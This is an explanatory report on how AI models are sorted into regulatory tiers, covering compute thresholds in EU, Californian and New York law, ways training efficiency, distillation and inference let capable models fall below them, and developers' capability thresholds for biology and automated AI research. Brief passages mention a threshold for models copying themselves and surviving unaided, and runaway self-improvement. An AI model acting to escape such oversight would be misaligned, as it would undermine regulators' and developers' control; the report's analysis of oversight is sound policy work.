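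The FDA has recently moved the boundary between medical devices and wellness products. In July 2025 it warned Whoop that a blood pressure feature on its wristband was an unauthorised medical device, rejecting the company's description of it as a wellness tool. In January 2026 it revised its guidance to allow non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure to count as wellness products, provided that the manufacturer doesn't present the figures as a way to diagnose or manage a disease. The revision doesn't change the wristband's accuracy, and a user with dangerously high blood pressure may still rely on the reading. The harm from a wrong reading is probably much the same however the manufacturer describes the product.

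A second revision in the same month concerned software that advises doctors. The FDA had treated a program that gives one specific recommendation as a device, while a program that lists several options could be exempt. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the doctor can check the reasoning. The change removes an incentive to add bad alternatives to a good answer. It also relies on doctors having time to check, the same assumption that makes human approval a weak safeguard in hiring. The eye-screening app would not benefit, because the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

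### The case for lighter routes

Supporters of lighter review argue that delay harms patients too. Suppose the eye-screening app would reach 50,000 people a year who currently get no screening, and 4 per cent of them have treatable disease. At IDx-DR's accuracy, it would find 1,740 of these 2,000 people, so a six-month wait for a notified body would delay 870 diagnoses.

Suppose the review would catch a fault that lowers the share of cases found from 87 to 60 per cent, resulting in 540 fewer diagnoses a year. If the app certainly had this fault, the review would be worth the delay as long as the fault would otherwise last more than about 19 months. If only one app in five had it, the expected loss would be 108 diagnoses a year, and the fault would have to last about eight years to justify the delay. On these figures, releasing the app at once and checking its results in use would be better.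 But the figures don't include the harm from false reassurance. A patient whom the app wrongly clears may skip the next appointment because of reassurance that someone still waiting for a first test hasn't had.

The 510(k) route seems to speed up the spread of useful technology. Once the FDA had assessed IDx-DR in detail, other companies could release similar programs without arguing again about whether software should diagnose eye disease. Fully assessing every minor variation on a well-understood product would take up reviewers' time for little gain.

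The best comparison of speed and safety predates the EU's 2017 regulation. Hwang and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2016 on 309 new devices, mainly for the heart, brain and joints. Of the 206 devices approved in both the EU and the United States, 63 per cent reached the EU first. But 27 per cent of the devices that the EU approved first later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of those that the United States approved first. After adjustment for other differences, the rate of alerts and recalls was nearly three times as high for devices that the EU approved first.

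Recalls need the usual caution here too, because companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first, expecting an easier review. But these were all novel devices with roughly similar uses, so the comparison is fairer than one between pacemakers and bandages. It suggests that quicker access reduced safety somewhat for devices of this kind, which are mostly implants. A bad implant is harder to undo than a faulty eye-screening app, which a company can withdraw within a day once someone has noticed the fault.

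## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold puts a model in the higher tier if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The class of a medical device or a hiring tool depends largely on how its developer describes its use, and a developer has much less room to argue about a count of operations than about a purpose. But the count doesn't measure what a model can do or how people use it, and some of the strongest models now need less training compute than lawmakers expected.

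### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and in about four more while the training software works out how to adjust it. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

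Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26.

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token needs 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above every threshold discussed here. The developer can check the estimate against its hardware records. For example, 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

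Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which work counts as training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Its developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. If the attempts total 5 trillion tokens, generating them takes 10^24 operations and learning from them takes another 3 × 10^24. This brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

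California's compute total includes later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Updates can therefore push a model over the threshold after its release. The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under its preamble, this includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data before release.

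### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use months before anyone can test the model. This gives a regulator time to prepare a review. California law favors this kind of trigger. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, officials who recommend changes to the state's definitions must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

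Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that large training runs need buildings, chips and electricity that others can detect, but that the EU, US and British approaches have all relied on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical check. A false figure would still be riskier for a developer than a vague statement of purpose, because a cloud company's bills record how many chips a customer used and for how long.

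Compute thresholds also exempt small developers. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million. The thirty-person hiring company will never come near either figure, so it can tell without a lawyer that the rule doesn't apply.

Two people who count the operations in the same training run should get nearly the same answer. If they use that count to estimate harm, however, both rely on the assumption that more compute means more harm, which may be wrong.

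### The rules so far

The AI Act applies its threshold to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Such a model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does above 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a database in which about 20 models appeared to be over this threshold at the end of 2024, and none over 10^26.

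Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also correct the opposite error by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its capabilities and number of users.

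In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but states kept using the threshold. California's governor had vetoed a bill with that threshold in 2024, questioning in his veto message whether computation and cost were the right basis for regulation. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same threshold.

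SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The National Law Review explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

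New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, combines the same two numbers. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 for safety duties.

| Rule | Training compute | Other condition | Main duties |
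|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the provider can rebut | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, frontier developer | 10^26 | None | Transparency report for each frontier model |
| California, large frontier developer | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published risk framework |
| New York | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Published risk framework, incident reports |
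| South Korea | 10^26 | Further criteria set by the government | Risk assessment and incident response |

The duties in California are fairly light. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no specific standard for managing catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage it. That may change, because in November 2026 the Governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If crossing the threshold brings stricter duties, developers will have more reason to stay below it.

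### Compute, capability and harm

Compute thresholds rest on the assumptions that training compute predicts what a model can do and that what it can do predicts how much harm it will cause. The second assumption is false for ordinary products. A hiring tool with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^18 operations to train, more than a million times fewer than the EU's threshold, and can still keep 50 people a year from getting a job interview. Lawmakers intended these thresholds to identify models that might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and a model's general ability is a more reasonable guide to those harms.

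Compute thresholds can miss specialised scientific models. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen even though its training took little compute. The 2023 executive order therefore set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A regulator that sets separate thresholds for dangerous subjects has to know in advance which subjects those are.

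For general models, the link between compute and capability is real. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168.

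On this estimate, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. The tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and California's therefore equals only about eight months of progress at the frontier.

### A fixed line and better methods

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. The time until it falls to a tenth is

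ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If a dangerous capability first appears in January 2027 in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, a developer could reproduce it with 10^25 by about April 2028 and with 10^24 by the summer of 2029. A trigger at 10^26 might catch the first model with the capability and miss nearly all the later ones. The later models may be more dangerous as a group because many more people can afford to make them.

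The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations implied gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range was 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the highest figures, which come from LLaMA 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude them. They also assumed that gains are the same at every scale, which may be wrong.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a more direct method and found slower progress. They trained small models with combinations of the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, these reduced it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. The result probably understates progress at the frontier, because the experiments used at most 10^19 operations and left out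 reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate ten times that of Ho and colleagues, though the discussion there gives reasons to think this is too high.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 44 months |
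| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50 times | 7 months |

These estimates imply that a fixed threshold stops corresponding to a given capability within a few years, which is often how long legislatures need to pass and amend a law. The exception is the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, which would mean no progress at all.

### Frontier models below 10^26

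In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that some frontier models are already below the American threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays an Anthropic employee's clarification that the figure also covers reinforcement learning.

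California's law may still cover Anthropic as a company. A firm becomes a frontier developer if it trains even one model above the 10^26 threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceed it. Anthropic would then need a risk framework, because its revenue is far above $500 million. But it would have to publish a report at release only for models above the threshold, so most of the 2026 Claude models would not have needed one. A rival that trained only models as efficient as those would have no duties under the law, however capable its products were.

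The European threshold of 10^25 operations has worked better because a model that used half or a fifth of 10^26 operations is still well above it. Kaplan wrote that many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26 but gave no figures, so some may be close to 10^25 or even below it.

### What the count leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to its compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four such methods, some of which are ordinary ways to save money that a developer might use without thinking about the law.

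Fine-tuning looked like the smallest gap when they wrote. They estimated that it improves a model's scores by about 2 per cent once it uses 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training, and suggested counting it above 15 per cent. Reinforcement learning has since made later training much more important. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3, which had much more training in reasoning, scored 149. A rule that left out later training would miss most of these differences. California's rule includes later training, but even a complete count measures only the amount of computation, and some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than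 others.

A developer can also reuse an existing model. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older one rather than from raw text alone. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can save up to 90 per cent of the compute. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations from scratch might then take only 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. They propose multiplying the compute count for such models by up to ten. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a simpler approach and covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million.

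Developers can also enlarge a trained model and continue training instead of starting again. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. For a model that would otherwise take 2 × 10^25 operations, the higher figure reduces the count to 4.8 × 10^24 and the lower to 1.6 × 10^25. An authority would need to know which kind of saving the developer achieved to correct the count.

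The largest gap is inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. Many recent models usually do better when they work through a problem at length or try it several times. Ord (2025) suggests a rough rule in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, in which each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in initial training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^26.8, which is above every threshold in the table.

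Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping well before that point. Extra inference helps most with problems that take people a long time or have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It is also expensive, so a developer can afford very large amounts for a few important tasks but not for millions of users. This expense limits ordinary harms more than catastrophic ones, because an attacker may need the model to solve only one hard problem.

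### Counting more or lowering the line

Counting inference compute toward the thresholds would be difficult. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds it surveys, including the EU's, do not address inference. Ord objects that existing thresholds classify a model, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model could be low-tier for one customer and high-tier for another.

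A regulator could instead add up the compute used for all of a model's inference. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates a trillion tokens a day uses about 2 × 10^23 operations daily and would reach 10^25 in 50 days. This total mostly measures popularity, so it is a poor sign of dangerous ability but a useful sign of ordinary harms, which grow with the number of people a system affects.

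Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. When he wrote, this would have covered a few models. Developers now commonly train models this way, so the second threshold would apply to most new models and work much like a general threshold of 10^24.

A more obvious repair is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years to track the same capability. If the true rate were fiftyfold, it should fall to 4 × 10^22, and if methods had not improved at all, it should stay at 10^26. An automatic formula that assumed sixfold gains could therefore set the threshold tens of times too high or too low. Lowering the threshold also brings in smaller developers, since 2.8 × 10^24 operations cost only about $4 million at the prices above.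 Lawmakers would have to choose between sparing small firms and tracking a fixed capability.

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues instead propose raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. This would exempt developers whose models are over 10^25 but no longer near the frontier. Given Kaplan's disclosure, raising the threshold looks unwise, because it would also exempt some models that are at the frontier.

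A May 2024 draft of a California bill that the governor later vetoed covered any model likely to perform at least as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute needed to trigger the law would have fallen as methods improved, without anyone having to estimate the rate of improvement. But a developer would have had to predict its model's test scores to know whether the law applied, so the legislature replaced the definition with a count of training operations and a $100 million cost condition.

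In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories set shared limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Unlike compute, loss reflects better methods and data. Kaplan objects that it leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that he also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. A compute threshold that counted only initial training would create a similar incentive.

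### Triggers based on the company

A regulator could classify AI companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which proposed a company's spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A large laboratory such as Anthropic would then have duties for all its powerful models, including those it uses only internally. It could not escape these duties by training more efficiently, because its tier would not depend on whether its next model took 10^25 or 10^27 operations.

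The revenue conditions in California and New York make the top tier smaller, because a company has to meet them in addition to the compute threshold. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and trained a frontier model, but has almost no revenue, isn't a large frontier developer under California's law. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million this year won't become one until next year. If either high compute or high research spending were enough, the law would cover both the start-up and a large laboratory with efficient models.

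Company-based triggers are weaker than compute thresholds at distinguishing between individual models. They would miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply, and they put a large company's harmless models under the same general duties as its dangerous ones. Firms can also manage their accounts to avoid a trigger, as Spanish companies did to stay below a tax authority's revenue line, but this matters less for a laboratory with billions of dollars in costs, which can't plausibly report spending of a few million. A company trigger seems most useful for deciding who must have a risk framework and tell the regulator about new models, with a different trigger used to select models for deeper review.

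### Do developers stay below the line on purpose?

There seems to be no published evidence that any developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the EU's threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. Her prediction is plausible, but she was not reporting an actual case.

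Anthropic's low figures are not good evidence of avoidance either. Every developer wants to use less compute because it is expensive, and the report that California requires costs very little compared with a $140 million training run. At current prices and under current legal duties, the wish to save money on chips explains the low figures much better than the wish to save on paperwork.

The Spanish tax study's method of looking for a cluster just below the threshold would not work here yet, because there are far too few large models. Most leading developers don't publish their compute, and Kaplan writes that outside estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. An investigator who relied on those estimates might have placed several models above 10^26 that were below it. Planning documents showing that a developer cut a training run short because of the threshold would be better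 evidence, but an authority would need the power to demand them.

### Compute as a first filter

The best-known critique of these thresholds is Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, so a threshold between them would have put the weaker model in the higher tier. Hooker also objects, according to Ansari's summary, that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training.

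Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a way to find models that deserve a closer look. They consider compute the best available tool for this because regulators can measure it early and cheaply and it is fairly hard to evade. They think tests of what a model can do, rather than its training compute, should determine which safeguards it needs.

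Hooker's evidence is strong against using compute to decide how dangerous a model is, and events since 2024 have mostly supported her. It is weaker against using compute as a first filter, which can tolerate many false alarms if each takes little time to handle. If 100 new models a year crossed a threshold of 10^24 and an official spent three days on each notification, the work would take 300 working days, or less than two people's time. Giving each model a full 100-day evaluation would take about 45 people. A regulator can therefore set a much lower threshold if it uses compute only as a filter.

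Even a low compute threshold misses models that stay under it through distillation or heavy inference, so regulators also need a way to add individual models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations, although it first has to learn that the model exists and is unusually capable. California's SB 53 gives the state no such power, which makes the law much more vulnerable to efficient training. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring many of the missing models back into scope for a year or two, but a power to designate individual models would keep working after the new threshold had also become too high.

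## Capability thresholds

Training compute can show which models deserve a closer look, but their capabilities then have to be tested. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the feared harm than a compute threshold is, and a developer can't stay below it by training more efficiently. Unlike compute, however, capability has to be estimated, and the largest developers still write the thresholds, choose most of the tests and judge the results themselves.

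### From a threat to a safeguard

Leading developers set out these rules in frontier safety frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.

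Staff test whether a model has reached the threshold, for example by asking it questions about laboratory problems. Managers then judge from all the evidence whether it has. If so, the company must have safeguards in place, including classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous conversations), limits on who can use the model without classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

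OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same chain but different terms. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level".

| Framework | Lower biology threshold | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Classifiers, access limits, security |
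| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a case for safety before release |

Anthropic also has a higher biology threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. In its September 2026 system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold.

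### Where the developer has a choice

The wording of a threshold leaves room for judgement. Suppose 2 per cent of determined novices could make a weapon without a model and 3 per cent could with one. A developer could describe this as an increase of 50 per cent or of one percentage point, and the phrase "significantly help" in a threshold doesn't specify which measure to use.

The developer also chooses the tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It did so because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In the current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't give much advance detail about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model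 is far enough away. That is probably true, but without that detail a company can choose which evidence to emphasise after seeing the results.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who manages the policy, then make the final judgement. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

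Developers can revise the rules too. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without help to a "checkpoint", after deciding that the ability didn't require stricter safeguards. In 2026 it rewrote its threshold for AI research in April and July, and its threshold for new weapons in May. Anthropic said the April change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, although the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise even its key commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

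Some of this revision is necessary, because a developer that kept its 2023 tests would now be measuring the wrong things. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold because it was badly written or because a model was about to reach it.

### A threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented case. It addresses the worry that AI could speed up its own development so much that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress.

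The second condition is met only if Anthropic can "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and methods that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, worth an 81-fold increase.

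The July revision excluded the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 as easy ideas ran out, and AI brought it back to 10. AI has then doubled progress, but the threshold isn't met because the overall rate hasn't risen. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well stay steady. The reasoning is sound, but the company adopted the change one week before the date covered by its next risk report, which had to judge whether the threshold had been crossed.

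### How the estimate rose

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from automated research as low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument for this rating in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people in METR's earlier research had judged the effects of using AI poorly.

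The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

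In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, much as Boeing's description of its flight-control software was technically correct. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

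On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

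The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. The baseline causes some of this spread. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. For example, a gain of 19 points in a year would be 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points, but only 1.6 times a baseline of 12.

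The evidence also depends on which models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also lists predictions that were too low, including researcher Ryan Greenblatt's prediction of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up for the year. An analyst who could see only released models would have detected the change later.

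### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is consistent with an overall factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the two numbers should be far apart, and the policy's own example gives nearly the same result.

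If the pace of progress doubles, from ninefold to 81-fold a year, while compute still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three normal years of better methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computer time for experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no more computer time than before, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so tripling that rate requires researchers who work nine times as fast. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

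The calculation makes the staff's answer of 12 more plausible, but also shows why a survey is a poor trigger. If researchers work six times as fast instead of 12, progress is well short of double. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, saw only the redacted public version and concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

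### Crossing a threshold on a forecast

Anthropic's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that moves up only when a crossing is more likely than not would stay in the lower tier, while one that has to rule out a crossing to stay there would have moved up long before. The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be.

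Anthropic's statements to investors changed within two weeks. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, warning that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research.

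Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for two years of clear data will act two years late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, and it doesn't say in the filing which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

A company can be liable to investors for leaving a known risk out of a filing like this one, which gives it a reason to be candid that a voluntary safety report doesn't. But investors may also like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

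Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development for AI systems to search for problems, and regularly test its models' values. It lists stricter measures, such as protection against the best-resourced states, as recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit" to following alone. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example if it clearly leads its competitors. This gives companies less reason to deny that they or their models belong in the higher tier, which should make honest classification more likely, but it also means the higher tier protects people less than its name suggests.

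### A biology test and a laboratory trial

For the biology thresholds, the disagreement is between a written test and a laboratory trial. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. In the following months, Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial whose result forecasters overestimated, and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2 per cent completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

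A model can do well on such a test and still not help a novice much. An expert writes the test questions and includes the relevant details. A novice whose cells have died may not know which details to mention, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Reading the right instructions also doesn't teach someone to handle a pipette. The test measures only what the model knows, so a trial is needed to measure what a particular group of people can do with the model in a limited time.

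The trial is better evidence about novices, but only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripling it. If models raised the chance of completing each of three independent tasks from 40 to 50 per cent, the share of people who complete all three would almost double, from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. A trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting that increase.

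The result also applies only to mid-2025 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. It doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who can ask better questions and may gain more. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's classification of Claude Opus 5.5 either, since that model is over a year newer than those in the trial. But a regulator relying on the written test alone would have expected far more successes than the trial found. So tests of knowledge can give regulators reason to suspect a model, but only trials with people can show how much it changes what they achieve. Those trials take months, so their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

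### Why test results go out of date

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Two models may both score 97 per cent even though one is far more capable on harder work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated and that it was less confident than before in its rating of "low". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that such abilities are also getting harder to measure in public models. When tests saturate, a developer has to rely more on surveys, forecasts and judgement, which are easier to interpret in its favour.

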